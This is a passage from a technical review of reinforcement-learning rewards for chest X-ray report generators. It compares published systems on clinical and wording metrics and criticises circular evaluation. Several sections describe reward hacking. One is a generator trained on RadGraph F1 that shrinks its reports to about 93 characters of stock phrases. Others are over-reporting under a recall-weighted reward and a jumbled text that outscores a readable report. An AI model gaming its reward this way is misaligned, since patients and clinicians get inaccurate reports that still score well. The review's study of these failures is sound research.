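Their finished system, CXRMate, also receives an earlier report on the same patient when there is one. They compared it with Miura and colleagues' two entity-reward generators on 1,624 MIMIC-CXR studies, using macro F1 over all 14 labels and counting uncertain labels as negative. The two generators, which had tied at 56.7, scored 0.235 with the exact reward and 0.311 with the entailing one, while CXRMate scored 0.357. On partial RadGraph F1, the entailing generator scored 0.320 and CXRMate 0.272. CXRMate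 and the entailing generator each led on a score close to its own reward or to the measure used to select it.

### How much of the gain comes from the clinical reward

These experiments show that reinforcement learning can raise clinical scores well beyond what SFT reaches, even on a score that was not part of the reward and on reports from other hospitals. They give less evidence of how much the clinical part of the reward contributed. Delbrouck and colleagues did not train their generator on BERTScore alone, so their 17.4-point gain in CheXbert F1 combines the effects of BERTScore and RadGraph. Miura and colleagues' generator offers a rough comparison because it started from almost the same F1 and reached 54.9 with BERTScore alone. On that basis, the partial RadGraph reward may have added about 7 points, and the complete RadGraph reward may have lowered F1 by a few points. However, the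 generators differ, and neither group reports the variation between repeated training runs.

Delbrouck and colleagues also published CheXbert F1 without its precision and recall. The score could therefore have risen to 62.2 even if the generator falsely reported more diseases, as happened in Miura and colleagues' results, although the better precision for RadGraph entities makes a large increase less likely. Both groups asked radiologists to compare generated reports, but each comparison used two different generators, so it cannot isolate the effect of the reward. Isolating it would require training the same generator with and without the clinical term and counting the false and missed findings in each case.

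## Training experiments with large vision-language models, 2025 and 2026

The groups in this section started from vision-language models with 3 to 8 billion weights, compared with about 26 million in the generator that Delbrouck and colleagues trained in 2022. A vision-language model joins an image encoder to a language model and comes already trained on large amounts of general images and text. GRPO has also replaced SCST, so training now compares four to sixteen sampled reports for each X-ray.

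Three of the groups built their rewards from disease labels. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *MRG-R1*, and Lu and colleagues, whose full system has the name DEER, both took the labels from CheXbert. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *OraPO*, had a language model assign them. The other two groups combined several scores. One developed the editing method of *EditGRPO*, and the other built UniRG-CXR, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, describe. (They are not the Liu and colleagues who devised the Clinically Coherent Reward in 2019.)

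RaTEScore represents the medical entities in two reports as vectors and compares them, so synonyms can match. CheXprompt uses GPT-4 to count the errors in a generated report by comparing it with the reference report.

| System | Base model | Sampled reports per X-ray | Reward | Data for reinforcement learning | Scores outside the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRG-R1 | HuatuoGPT-Vision, 7 billion weights | 4 | similarity of CheXbert labels (weight 0.75), format (0.25) | MIMIC-CXR, about 222,800 samples; IU-Xray | none |
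| DEER | Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 8 | 14-label CheXbert F1, later also BLEU-2 | a fifth of 270,790 MIMIC-CXR samples | GREEN, RadGraph F1 |
| OraPO | Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 8 | F-score over 14 labels | 1,000 studies from each of CheXpert Plus and MIMIC-CXR | radiologists' labels for 200 X-rays |
| EditGRPO | Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 5, plus 5 edited copies | RadGraph F1 + 14-label CheXbert F1 + RaTEScore | about a quarter of 146,893 MIMIC-CXR studies; three other collections | GREEN |
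| UniRG-CXR | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 16 | BERTScore, CheXbert similarity and RadGraph F1, later also CheXprompt | four collections, over 560,000 studies | RaTEScore |

### Why a gain on the trained score proves little

Evaluating a generator on the score used to train it is circular. If a group trains a generator on CheXbert F1, a rise in that score shows that the optimisation worked, but not necessarily that the reports are more correct. The generator could also have gained by naming more diseases or by using phrases that CheXbert labels readily.

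Tests are harder when they use metrics held out from training, X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, or macro F1, which counts rare findings as much as common ones. The trained generator should also be compared with the same generator before reinforcement learning, because a comparison with another group's system mixes the effect of the reward with the effects of the base model and the data.

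Scores vary in how independent they are of the reward. Macro F1 over CheXbert labels differs from the F1 in the reward, but it uses the same labels and so is affected by the same CheXbert labeling errors.

An experiment with UniRG-CXR shows why held-out metrics matter. In one training run, Liu and colleagues used every score except CheXprompt in the reward. The CheXprompt error count across 1,024 validation reports fluctuated and did not consistently fall. Once they added CheXprompt to the reward, the count fell steadily. Training on the other scores had therefore done little to reduce a separate count of errors, and the later fall was a gain on a score used in training.

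### Signed labels and a reward for format

The reward in *MRG-R1* fixes one weakness of label F1, which treats a denied finding and an unmentioned one alike. Wang and colleagues drop "No Finding" and turn the other 13 CheXbert labels into numbers: 1 for positive or uncertain, −1 for negative and 0 for blank. The score is the cosine similarity between the two reports' lists of numbers. For the reference report "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax.", it gives these values if CheXbert makes no mistakes:

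| Generated report | 14-label F1 | Signed similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Large right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. | 1 | 1 |
| Small left pleural effusion. | 1 | 0.71 |
| Small left pleural effusion. Mild left basal atelectasis. No pneumothorax. | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Small left pleural effusion. Large left pneumothorax. | 0.67 | 0 |
| No pleural effusion or pneumothorax. | 0 | 0 |

The reward now penalizes omitting "no pneumothorax", and it penalizes reporting a pneumothorax that the radiologist ruled out far more than falsely reporting atelectasis. It still does not penalize getting a finding's size or side wrong.

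Wang and colleagues then apply a margin $m$ to the similarity $c$. A similarity at or below $m$ gives a reward of 0, and a higher one gives $(c-m)/(1-m)$. They expect this stretching to help GRPO by spreading the rewards apart, but GRPO's normalisation cancels any stretching that applies to the whole group. Above the margin, the formula therefore only changes the weight of the clinical reward relative to the format reward, and it removes differences in clinical reward between reports that fall below the margin.

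The model earns the format reward by writing some reasoning between one pair of markers and the report between another. A simple rule checks that the markers are present, in order, and have text between them. Nothing checks the reasoning itself, so it could contradict the report or the X-ray without lowering the reward. EditGRPO omits the reasoning step on the grounds that a radiology report already sets out the reasoning from image to diagnosis.

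The results, in CheXbert F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, show how much the format alone can do:

| Training | IU-Xray | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 19.5 |
| SFT | 5.0 | 14.6 |
| Format reward only | 29.7 | 26.6 |
| Label F1 and format | 51.4 | 29.5 |
| Signed similarity and format | 51.9 | 40.4 |

A reward with no medical content raised F1 on IU-Xray by 23 points, so part of the gain from reinforcement learning here probably comes from getting the model to write text that resembles a report.

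The gain of nearly 26 points over SFT on MIMIC-CXR is also misleading. SFT made the model worse, and R2GenCMN, an older and much smaller supervised generator, reaches 27.8 on MIMIC-CXR and 50.5 on IU-Xray. The fairest comparison in the table is between the two clinical rewards, where signed similarity beats label F1 by 11 points on MIMIC-CXR and half a point on IU-Xray. All of these are CheXbert scores, so the experiment has no held-out metric.

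The format reward had no consistent effect once the clinical reward was in place. It raised precision from 36.1 to 45.3 and lowered recall from 44.7 to 37.7 on MIMIC-CXR, but lowered precision and raised recall on IU-Xray.

### Weighting the words that CheXbert notices

GRPO gives every word of a report the same advantage, whether the word is "effusion" or "there". Lu and colleagues multiply the advantage by a weight for each word. If $A_i$ is the advantage of report $i$, the word at position $t$ gets

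$$A_i^t = A_i\,(1 + \beta s_i^t),$$

where $\beta$ is 1 in their main experiments and $s_i^t$ measures the word's influence on CheXbert. To compute $s_i^t$, they take the diseases that are positive in the reference report, add up CheXbert's scores for them on the generated report, and measure how strongly that sum responds to a small change in the word's vector.

Hiding the 10% of words with the highest weights in each of 10,000 sampled reports changed the CheXbert labels in 32.7% of cases, compared with 16.4% for words chosen at random. This confirms that the weights pick out the words CheXbert uses, which are not always the words that matter to a doctor. "Left" and "small", for example, do not affect any label, so they probably get little extra weight. The words of an invented finding may also get little extra weight, because the calculation considers only diseases in the reference report.

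The table gives their results on MIMIC-CXR. "Selected" means that they chose X-rays on which the generator's sampled reports had disagreed.

| Training | Data for reinforcement learning | Precision | Recall | CheXbert F1 | GREEN | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | – | 0.441 | 0.386 | 0.385 | – | – |
| GRPO | all | 0.503 | 0.576 | 0.507 | 0.261 | 0.246 |
| GRPO | 20% | 0.520 | 0.549 | 0.502 | 0.278 | 0.262 |
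| Word weights | all | 0.519 | 0.576 | 0.516 | 0.311 | 0.289 |
| Word weights (DEER) | 20%, selected | 0.493 | 0.614 | 0.516 | 0.258 | 0.231 |

Most of the gain in F1 came from reinforcement learning itself, and the word weights added only 0.009 on the full data. Precision and recall both rose, which is better than in some of the earlier experiments, where one rose as the other fell.

The last two rows tie on CheXbert F1, the trained score, but differ on the held-out scores, GREEN and RadGraph F1. The word-weighted generator trained on all the data has a GREEN score of 0.311, while DEER has 0.258. Plain GRPO on 20% of the data also beats DEER on both held-out scores, despite a lower CheXbert F1. So does EKAGen, a supervised generator with a CheXbert F1 of only 0.397, a GREEN score of 0.282 and a RadGraph F1 of 0.246. Lu and colleagues' conclusion that a fifth of the data is enough holds for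 CheXbert F1, but the held-out scores are higher with the full data when the words are weighted. They give neither GREEN nor RadGraph F1 for their SFT model, so it is unclear from the table whether reinforcement learning improved those scores.

The label reward also damages the wording. When trained on F1 alone, the generator scored 0.046 on BLEU-4, about half the SFT model's 0.094. Lu and colleagues therefore train first on F1 alone and then on F1 plus 0.25 times BLEU-2, which counts shared word pairs. This brought BLEU-4 back up to 0.097, with an F1 of 0.516. Using both terms from the start gave a BLEU-4 of 0.081 and an F1 of 0.510. They argue that combining the two too early lowers accuracy, but a difference of 0.006 in F1 could easily come from chance variation between training runs.

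### Over-reporting in OraPO

Chen and colleagues skipped SFT and applied GRPO directly to a general model that knew little radiology. In the first 50 steps, about 30% of the groups earned no reward for any of their eight reports, so GRPO had nothing to learn from. *OraPO* adds a DPO step that prefers the radiologist's report to the generator's failed ones. The loss for each X-ray is

$$L = (1-w)\,L_{\text{GRPO}} + w\,L_{\text{DPO}},$$

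where $w$ rises from 0.05 towards 0.15 as more of the sampled reports earn zero.

For the reward, GPT-4.1 splits the generated report into short factual statements, and a language model then decides which of the 14 labels those statements support. Precision $P$ and recall $R$ against the reference labels give the reward

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}.$$

A $\beta$ above 1 favours recall. Chen and colleagues call their method deliberately recall-oriented. This $\beta$ is unrelated to Lu and colleagues' word weight.

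The pooled results on MIMIC-CXR, which Chen, Yu and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material of OraPO*, publish, are a precision of 0.342, a recall of 0.811 and an F1 of 0.481. The order of the columns is not in doubt, because the text gives the recall as 0.811 and the three numbers fit the formula for F1. The table converts them into counts for every 1,000 positive labels in the reference reports, next to MambaXray-L, a supervised generator with 1.27 million training examples:

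| | OraPO | MambaXray-L |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly reported | 811 | 460 |
| Falsely reported | 1,560 | 360 |
| Missed | 189 | 540 |
| Total errors | 1,749 | 900 |
| Micro F1 | 0.481 | 0.505 |

OraPO makes nearly twice as many errors as MambaXray-L, although their F1 values differ by only 0.024. Its reports contain about 2.4 positive labels for each one in the reference reports, and about two thirds of its positive labels are wrong when judged against those references. With $\beta = 2$, for example, OraPO would score 0.64 and MambaXray-L 0.48, so a reward of this form can give a much higher score to the generator with more errors.

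Chen and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that a missed abnormality can delay treatment, whereas a false one usually just means some extra checking for a radiologist. Their argument is reasonable for a screening tool with a modest number of false alarms. But when two out of three reported findings are false, the radiologist has to check every one against the image, and the draft saves little work. If nobody checks, the false findings lead to further scans and treatment.

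The over-reporting has several likely causes. Chen and colleagues balanced the labels in their 1,000 training studies, so rare diseases appeared far more often than they do in a hospital. The language model that assigned the labels also did so on weak evidence. In one example from the supplement, it accepted the vague phrase "Left perihilar opacity with patchy distribution" as support for lung opacity, consolidation and pneumonia.

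That report matches all four reference labels, and Chen and colleagues present it as a success. But the radiologist placed the opacity in the left lower lobe, called the heart outline normal and saw no change on a follow-up X-ray. The generated report places the opacity near the centre of the lung and describes both the heart outline and the effusion as having grown. It also includes "LVED: 55-57 mm", apparently the width of the left ventricle, which a chest X-ray does not show.

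On CheXpert Plus, the DPO step seems to have helped. Adding it to GRPO with the same reward raised macro precision from 0.204 to 0.237 and recall from 0.605 to 0.832. Another row of that comparison, for GRPO with a simpler reward, cannot be right, because it lists a macro F1 of 0.089 with a precision of 0.026, and F1 can never be more than twice the precision.

The most independent test uses 200 X-rays that three radiologists labelled from the images, so errors in reference reports do not affect the scores. OraPO's macro F1 on this test is 0.288, compared with 0.280 for MambaXray-L and 0.301 for GPT-5, which had no special training for the task. OraPO's lead over MambaXray-L is tiny for a test of 200 X-rays. OraPO's recall is still about twice MambaXray-L's (0.641 against 0.326), but its precision is lower (0.234 against 0.395).

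### Collapse to normal reports

The same base model can fail in the opposite direction when it is trained with GRPO without SFT. In *EditGRPO*, a generator trained this way often produced a generic statement that there was no abnormality. Its micro F1 on the five main labels was 0.117, compared with 0.563 after SFT.

They blame the large number of normal X-rays. Suppose 40% of the reference reports are normal. A generator that always writes a normal report gets a label F1 of 1 on those, because "No Finding" matches, and 0 on the rest, which averages 0.40. A generator that tries to name diseases but reads X-rays badly may average only 0.20, so training favours the normal report. Once all the sampled reports are normal, they get the same reward, and GRPO has no signal to move the generator away from them.

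Training without SFT can avoid both failures. Liu and colleagues also trained a version of their model by reinforcement learning alone, and it scored 0.435 on CheXbert similarity on MIMIC-CXR, slightly above the SFT version's 0.426. They used a larger model and a reward that included BERTScore, either of which may have helped.

SFT can also produce a generator that reports almost nothing. On IU-Xray, a small collection with many normal X-rays, the EditGRPO group's SFT model had an F1 of exactly 0 on the five main labels. Its 14-label micro F1 was nevertheless 0.525. The macro F1 was 0.0497, and 14 times that is 0.70, which is what one label with an F1 of 0.70 and thirteen labels with 0 would give. The one label is presumably "No Finding". A 14-label score of about 50 on IU-Xray, such as R2GenCMN's, is therefore weak evidence that a generator can detect disease there. (MRG-R1's similar figure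 is harder to judge, because its reward leaves out "No Finding".)

### Editing the sampled reports

If all sampled reports miss a finding, GRPO cannot teach the generator to report it. EditGRPO therefore adds an edited copy of each sampled report to the group. A program extracts the findings from the sampled and the reference report and applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If a sentence contradicts the reference, for instance by denying an effusion that the radiologist saw, the program replaces it with the radiologist's sentence.
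2. If a sentence contains a finding that the reference lacks, the program replaces it with a closely related reference sentence, or deletes it if there is none.
3. If the reference contains a finding that the report lacks, the program adds the radiologist's sentence at the end.

The edited copy usually earns a higher reward than the original. Because the two differ by only about one sentence, the difference in reward can be attributed to that sentence. Replacing text at the level of the whole report made training unstable and lowered the average score from 0.472 to 0.438.

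The generator may also learn from the edits to write sentences that the X-ray does not support, for example when the radiologist relied on other knowledge of the patient. The developers reduce this risk by giving the generator earlier images and the reason for the examination.

EditGRPO also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, following a variant called Dr. GRPO. Small differences in reward then stay small. This seems to matter, because ordinary GRPO after SFT did worse than SFT alone. The table shows the results on MIMIC-CXR:

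| Score | SFT | SFT + GRPO | SFT + Dr. GRPO | SFT + EditGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXbert micro F1, 14 labels | 0.514 | 0.478 | 0.547 | 0.559 |
| CheXbert macro F1, 14 labels | 0.334 | 0.304 | 0.348 | 0.367 |
| CheXbert micro F1, 5 labels | 0.563 | 0.538 | 0.605 | 0.612 |
| CheXbert macro F1, 5 labels | 0.474 | 0.453 | 0.502 | 0.524 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.294 | 0.296 | 0.296 | 0.284 |
| RaTEScore | 0.543 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.571 |
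| GREEN (held out) | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.363 | 0.383 |
| Average | 0.440 | 0.423 | 0.453 | 0.472 |

RadGraph F1 fell slightly even though it was one of the three terms in the reward. It fell more on ReXGradient, from 0.329 to 0.299. This can happen when the reward is a sum of scores, because a gain in one term can outweigh a loss in another. The developers attribute the fall to RadGraph's sensitivity to exact wording, which SFT teaches directly. The UniRG-CXR experiments support this explanation. Reinforcement learning alone reached a RadGraph F1 of 0.198, well below the SFT version's 0.236, although it scored higher on BERTScore and CheXbert similarity.

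The 3.4% average improvement claimed in the abstract of *EditGRPO* is the gain over SFT in percentage points, averaged over seven scores and four collections. Six of the seven scores come from programs that also supplied the reward, four of them from CheXbert. The seventh, GREEN, was not used in the reward. It rose by 2.4 points on MIMIC-CXR, 3.3 on ReXGradient, 7.1 on IU-Xray and 0.7 on PadChest-GR, a small bilingual collection, which also averages 3.4 points. Of the five experiments, this is the clearest evidence that a clinical reward improved a score that was not part of it, although GREEN agrees only weakly with radiologists on generated reports.

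### Training on the leaderboard's formula

*ReXrank*, the public leaderboard, ranks generators by 1/RadCliQ, so that higher is better. UniRG-CXR's reward takes its weights from the same formula:

$$r = 0.370\,\text{BERTScore} + 0.253\,\text{CheXbert similarity} + 0.377\,\text{RadGraph F1}.$$

Liu and colleagues also list BLEU among their targets but give it no weight in this reward. After one pass through the data with this reward, they trained for a second pass with an added error term, $0.5/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of errors CheXprompt counts. This term rewards corrections most in reports that are already nearly right: removing the only error in a report raises it by 0.25, while going from four errors to three raises it by 0.025. The second pass also had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.03, to keep the generator from drifting towards text that scores well on CheXprompt without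 being better.

In February 2026, UniRG-CXR ranked first on all four of the leaderboard's datasets, both for findings alone and for findings with an impression. It beat the previous best 1/RadCliQ score by more than 50% on ReXGradient and IU-Xray.

That percentage exaggerates the difference, because the reciprocal grows quickly as RadCliQ approaches zero. A separate test shows the effect. Liu and colleagues trained a version without any IU-Xray data and compared it on IU-Xray with MedGemma and MedVersa, two of the strongest rivals:

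| Score on IU-Xray | Better of the two rivals | UniRG-CXR | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 52.4 | 56.7 | 8% |
| CheXbert similarity | 61.4 | 66.0 | 8% |
| RadGraph F1 | 24.5 | 28.8 | 18% |
| 1/RadCliQ | 1.48 | 2.01 | 36% |

Two passes of reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised UniRG-CXR's 1/RadCliQ on MIMIC-CXR from 0.96 to 1.11. BERTScore rose from 0.421 to 0.449, CheXbert similarity from 0.426 to 0.478 and RadGraph F1 from 0.236 to 0.267. However, the reward includes these last three metrics, and the SFT model did not get two extra passes of training. UniRG-CXR also leads on RaTEScore, which was not in the reward, but Liu and colleagues compare it on this metric only with other groups' systems, so its lead could come from the data or the larger base model.

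They use the same measure to justify the reward's design. Replacing the reward with one from a language model judge lowered 1/RadCliQ from 1.23 to 0.77. But the original reward is built from RadCliQ's own coefficients, so the comparison favors it and does not show which generator wrote the more accurate reports.

A further test suggests how much 1/RadCliQ depends on style. When a patient had at least four earlier X-rays, copying the previous report scored 0.90, while GPT-5 scored 0.92 and UniRG-CXR 1.39. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that GPT-5 hardly improves on copying. Another explanation is that an out-of-date copied report can still score well because it uses the hospital's phrasing, which BERTScore and RadGraph F1 reward. Even when the radiologist described a new development, copying scored 0.78 and GPT-5 only 0.86.

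### Other hospitals and rare findings

Testing on another hospital's X-rays can show whether a generator has only learned local phrasing. The gains in these tests are smaller or less certain. DEER, trained on MIMIC-CXR, had a CheXbert F1 of 0.230 on IU-Xray, the highest among the systems that Lu and colleagues compared. However, the next best system had 0.225, and Lu and colleagues did not test their own SFT model on IU-Xray.

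*EditGRPO* does include that comparison. Its abstract reports a gain of 5.9% on unseen collections, again in percentage points, which is the average of 3.2 on IU-Xray and 8.5 on PadChest-GR. The PadChest-GR gain is doubtful because six of the seven scores listed there for the SFT model trained on MIMIC-CXR are identical, to four decimals, to those of a different model trained on PadChest-GR itself. Five scores in the next row also match those of another model trained on PadChest-GR. Someone probably copied the wrong rows, and the real gain on PadChest-GR is unknown.

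On IU-Xray, EditGRPO improved the generator's agreement with the radiologists on five diseases, raising micro F1 on the five main labels, a score used in training, from 0.258 to 0.364. The held-out GREEN score, which rates the report as a whole, rose only from 0.642 to 0.645.

UniRG-CXR had the largest test of this kind, on 11,815 studies from a private US collection not used in its training. It scored 1.11 on 1/RadCliQ, compared with 0.92 for MedGemma, so its lead carried over to new hospitals. Without results for the SFT version, it is unclear how much of that lead came from reinforcement learning.

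EditGRPO slightly improved the reporting of rare findings. Macro F1 over 14 labels rose from 0.334 to 0.367 on MIMIC-CXR and from 0.197 to 0.216 on ReXGradient. A variant that kept the division by the standard deviation scored higher on MIMIC-CXR, at 0.379, though its average over all seven scores was lower. The developers also tested an extra reward for correctly naming rare conditions. It lowered macro F1 on IU-Xray from 6.1% to 5.5%, but both values are so low that the difference means little.

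Macro F1 can also favour over-reporting of rare findings, which matters for any reward that favours recall. A generator that never reports a fracture gets an F1 of 0 for fractures. If 4% of patients have one, a generator that reports a fracture in everybody gets 0.08, even though it is useless in practice. Based on the label frequencies in the Stanford reports used to train CheXbert, marking all 14 observations as positive in every report would give a macro F1 of roughly 0.26, or 0.32 if uncertain labels count as positive.

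On CheXpert Plus, which comes from the same hospital, OraPO has a macro F1 of 0.341, with a precision of 0.237 and a recall of 0.832. DEER has a macro F1 of 0.355, with a precision of 0.371 and a recall of 0.387. The F1 values are almost the same, but OraPO's reports contain far more false findings and omit far fewer real ones than DEER's.

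## What happens when only the reward is changed

The most direct way to test a reward is to start several training runs from the same generator, with the same X-rays and algorithm, and change only the scoring program. If one run produces worse reports than the others, its reward is the likely cause.

Gundersen and colleagues ran this experiment on RadVLM, their 8-billion-parameter generator. They applied GRPO to their SFT-trained version with four different rewards: RadCliQ, BERTScore, GLEU and the complete variant of RadGraph F1. GLEU measures shared wording by counting the runs of one to four words that two texts have in common and taking the lower of precision and recall.

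| Reward | CheXbert micro F1 | CheXbert macro F1 | RadGraph F1 | GREEN | RadCliQ (lower is better) | Characters per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 49.0 | 30.5 | 19.0 | 29.1 | 1.14 | 207 |
| RadCliQ | 57.0 | 33.4 | 25.8 | 32.7 | 0.86 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 56.5 | 35.1 | 23.9 | 33.1 | 0.93 | 206 |
| GLEU | 56.0 | 35.1 | 25.3 | 33.7 | 0.92 | 209 |
| RadGraph F1 (complete) | 34.1 | 18.4 | 20.1 | 23.5 | 1.20 | 93 |

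Training on RadCliQ, BERTScore or GLEU improved every score in the table. Training on RadGraph F1 more than halved the length of the reports, cut CheXbert micro F1 by about 15 points, and raised RadGraph F1 by only 1.1. Training on RadCliQ, which includes RadGraph F1 as one component, raised RadGraph F1 by 6.8.

The BERTScore and GLEU runs are more persuasive successes than the RadCliQ run. Their rewards don't use disease labels, a RadGraph graph or GREEN's language model, so CheXbert F1, RadGraph F1 and GREEN are all held-out metrics, whereas only GREEN is held out for the RadCliQ run. Gundersen and colleagues suspect that longer reports explain part of the high GREEN scores after training on BERTScore and GLEU. Length could explain the small lead over the RadCliQ run, but not the gain over SFT, because the SFT reports were just as long.

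Even a composite reward can rank two generators wrongly. Gundersen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL, the general model from which they built RadVLM, using GRPO with RadCliQ as the reward and no SFT on X-rays. Its RadCliQ score was 1.05, better than the 1.14 of RadVLM after SFT, but it did worse on GREEN (25.8 against 29.1) and CheXbert macro F1 (22.3 against 30.5).

### Why a short report can pay

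For a sense of what 93 characters can hold, the following text has 92:

*There is no pleural effusion or pneumothorax. The lungs are clear. The heart size is normal.*

A simple rule determines when a longer report earns a higher F1. Suppose the generated report has $g$ items, the reference report has $r$, and $m$ of them match, so that F1 is $2m/(g+r)$. Another sentence adds $k$ items, of which $j$ match. F1 rises only if

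$$\frac{j}{k} > \frac{m}{g+r} = \frac{F_1}{2}.$$

If a reference report has 20 items and a generated report has four, all of which match, the F1 is 8/24, or 0.33. Another sentence would therefore raise F1 only if more than a sixth of its items matched. A description of an opacity that adds ten items lowers F1 to 0.29 if one matches and raises it to 0.35 if two do.

Under the complete variant, sentences that deny a finding pass this test more easily than sentences that describe one. "No pneumothorax" adds a single item, which matches whenever the radiologist also denied a pneumothorax. A sentence about an opacity adds mostly relations, and only about a fifth of the relations in Delbrouck and colleagues' generated reports earned credit, even after training on the complete reward. A generator that reads X-rays poorly can therefore earn a higher reward by stopping after a few stock phrases.

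The rule doesn't fully explain reports as short as RadVLM's. At an F1 of 0.2, adding a sentence raises the score if more than 10% of its items match, which is a low threshold. The RadCliQ run also had a much higher RadGraph F1 with reports nearly twice as long, so 93 characters was probably not the best length even for the RadGraph reward.

The cause is uncertain because Gundersen and colleagues trained on the complete variant but evaluated with the partial one. If the complete score rose sharply during training, the generator exploited the reward, which fits their description of "strong signs of reward hacking". If it barely rose, training got stuck on short reports and failed to improve the score it was optimizing. The partial score of 20.1 is compatible with both explanations. Either way, the result is equally bad for a patient, and CheXbert F1 and GREEN would have detected it.

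The training formula may have made the reports shorten faster. It averages over the words in each report before averaging over reports, so it reinforces each word in a short, high-scoring report more strongly than each word in a long one. But all four runs used the same formula, so it cannot explain why only one collapsed to short reports.

### A jumble that outscores a readable report

*REVA-PO* gives a more extreme example of what RadGraph F1 can reward. The reference report describes a normal X-ray, with clear lungs, no effusion or pneumonia, a normal heart size and intact bones. A readable candidate report makes the same points in slightly different words. Another begins "lungs lungs clear clear. pneumonia no no no effusion effusion no" and continues in the same way.

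| Candidate | RadGraph F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Readable report | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| Jumble | 0.750 | 0.029 |

RadGraph F1 compares sets, so the jumbled report is not penalized for repeating words. But the readable report loses credit for using the synonyms "cardiac silhouette" and "osseous" where the radiologist wrote "heart size" and "bony".

The paper does not state whether a generator produced the jumble or the researchers wrote it. If they wrote it, the example proves that the reward can be exploited, but not that training leads a generator to exploit it. In their own training run on RadGraph F1, BLEU-4 rose slightly, from 0.118 to 0.123. It would have been far lower if the generator had learned to scramble its words, which suggests that training did not have this effect.

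### The case for rewarding wording

*REVA-PO*'s developers concluded that neither RadGraph F1 nor label F1 makes a good reward, and they trained on BLEU-4 instead. BLEU-4 combines four precisions, for runs of one, two, three and four words, and lowers the score of a text that is too short. The generator has 7 billion weights and samples four reports per X-ray. The table gives the results on MIMIC-CXR, with labels from the rule-based CheXpert labeller and uncertain labels counted as negative:

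| Reward | BLEU-4 | Label precision | Label recall | CheXpert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 0.118 | 0.526 | 0.431 | 0.474 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.123 | 0.529 | 0.440 | 0.480 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.143 | 0.569 | 0.455 | 0.506 |

A third reward, CheXpert F1, led to a collapse early in training every time the developers tried it.

The gain in CheXpert F1 from BLEU-4 is evidence for a wording reward, because that run did not use CheXpert F1 in its reward or to choose the checkpoint (a saved version of the generator). Precision and recall both rose. The result agrees with the GLEU and BERTScore runs on RadVLM, and with Miura and colleagues' finding that BERTScore alone produced most of their gain in CheXbert F1.

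To explain why wording helps, the developers checked how often BLEU-4 and CheXpert F1 would push training in the same direction. They sampled four reports for each of 2,130 validation X-rays and calculated each report's advantage under both scores. The advantages had the same sign for 75.6% of the reports before reinforcement learning and 80.5% after it. The same report ranked best under both scores for 61.9% of the X-rays before and 78.2% after.

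Two unrelated scores would agree on the sign about half the time and on the best report about a quarter of the time, so the agreement before training is substantial. Still, for roughly one report in four, BLEU-4 would not push the generator in the same direction as CheXpert F1. *REVA-PO* interprets the rise after training as a sign that good wording and correct diagnosis have become closely linked. The rise could also come from the sampled reports becoming more alike, as usually happens in reinforcement learning. If all four reports are identical, every advantage is zero under both scores, which counts as agreement, and the usual way of breaking ties would pick the same report under both. *REVA-PO* does not report how many groups were like this.

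BLEU-4 has a serious weakness as a measure of correctness. Suppose the radiologist wrote:

*The lungs are clear. There is no pleural effusion or pneumothorax. The heart size is normal.*

A generated report that copies this text but ends with "enlarged" instead of "normal" has a BLEU-4 of 0.93, ignoring punctuation. "Lungs clear. No effusion or pneumothorax. Normal heart size." is correct but scores 0 because it shares no run of four words with the reference. A reward like this works only if reports with similar wording tend to have similar findings.

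In one of the developers' own runs, which trained on BLEU-4 without a KL penalty, BLEU-4 rose from 0.118 to 0.132 but CheXpert F1 fell from 0.474 to 0.463. RadGraph F1 rose from 0.220 to 0.235, so the drop did not show up in that score.

The comparison between BLEU-4 and RadGraph F1 may also favour BLEU-4. During training, the generator periodically returns to the checkpoint with the best validation score, which is the sum of several measures of wording plus RadGraph F1 at a tenth of the weight of each. If the RadGraph run used the same rule, it kept returning to checkpoints chosen mainly for their wording. The system also adjusts the KL penalty for each report. With an ordinary fixed penalty, the BLEU-4 run reached a CheXpert F1 of only 0.484, compared with 0.480 for the RadGraph run.

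Finally, a separate image classifier predicts which of the 14 labels are positive, and the prompt lists them, so the generator doesn't have to find every disease by itself. A wording reward may do well here because the generator mostly has to learn how to phrase diagnoses it has been given. The classifier probably isn't the whole explanation, since BLEU-4 training improved the clinical scores by 8.8% over the warm-up model even when the developers skipped the supervised stage that introduces these labels.

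### Why one label reward collapsed

*REVA-PO* attributes the collapse under CheXpert F1 to the reward's variance, arguing that large differences in reward within a group make the gradients noisy and training unstable. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which cancels any difference in spread between two rewards. Training depends on how often a difference in reward reflects a difference in report quality, which the spread alone does not measure.

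Other groups have trained on label rewards without such a collapse:

| Study | Reports sampled per X-ray | X-ray studies or samples | Labeller | Other terms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *REVA-PO* | 4 | 10,000 | rule-based CheXpert | KL penalty | early collapse |
| Wang and colleagues (*MRG-R1*) | 4 | about 222,800 | CheXbert | format | F1 of 29.5, against 26.6 for format alone |
| Lu and colleagues (DEER) | 8 | up to 270,790 | CheXbert | BLEU-2 late in training | F1 from 0.385 to over 0.50 |
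| Chen and colleagues (*OraPO*) | 8 | 1,000 per collection | language model | DPO | high recall, many false findings |

No single column explains the difference. Wang and colleagues also sampled four reports per X-ray, and Chen and colleagues used far fewer studies. In one experiment, Lu and colleagues trained on label F1 alone, which made the wording worse but the labels more accurate. The rule-based labeller can't be the only cause either, because the 2019 group that devised the Clinically Coherent Reward also used it, though they rewarded agreement on absent conditions as well as present ones.

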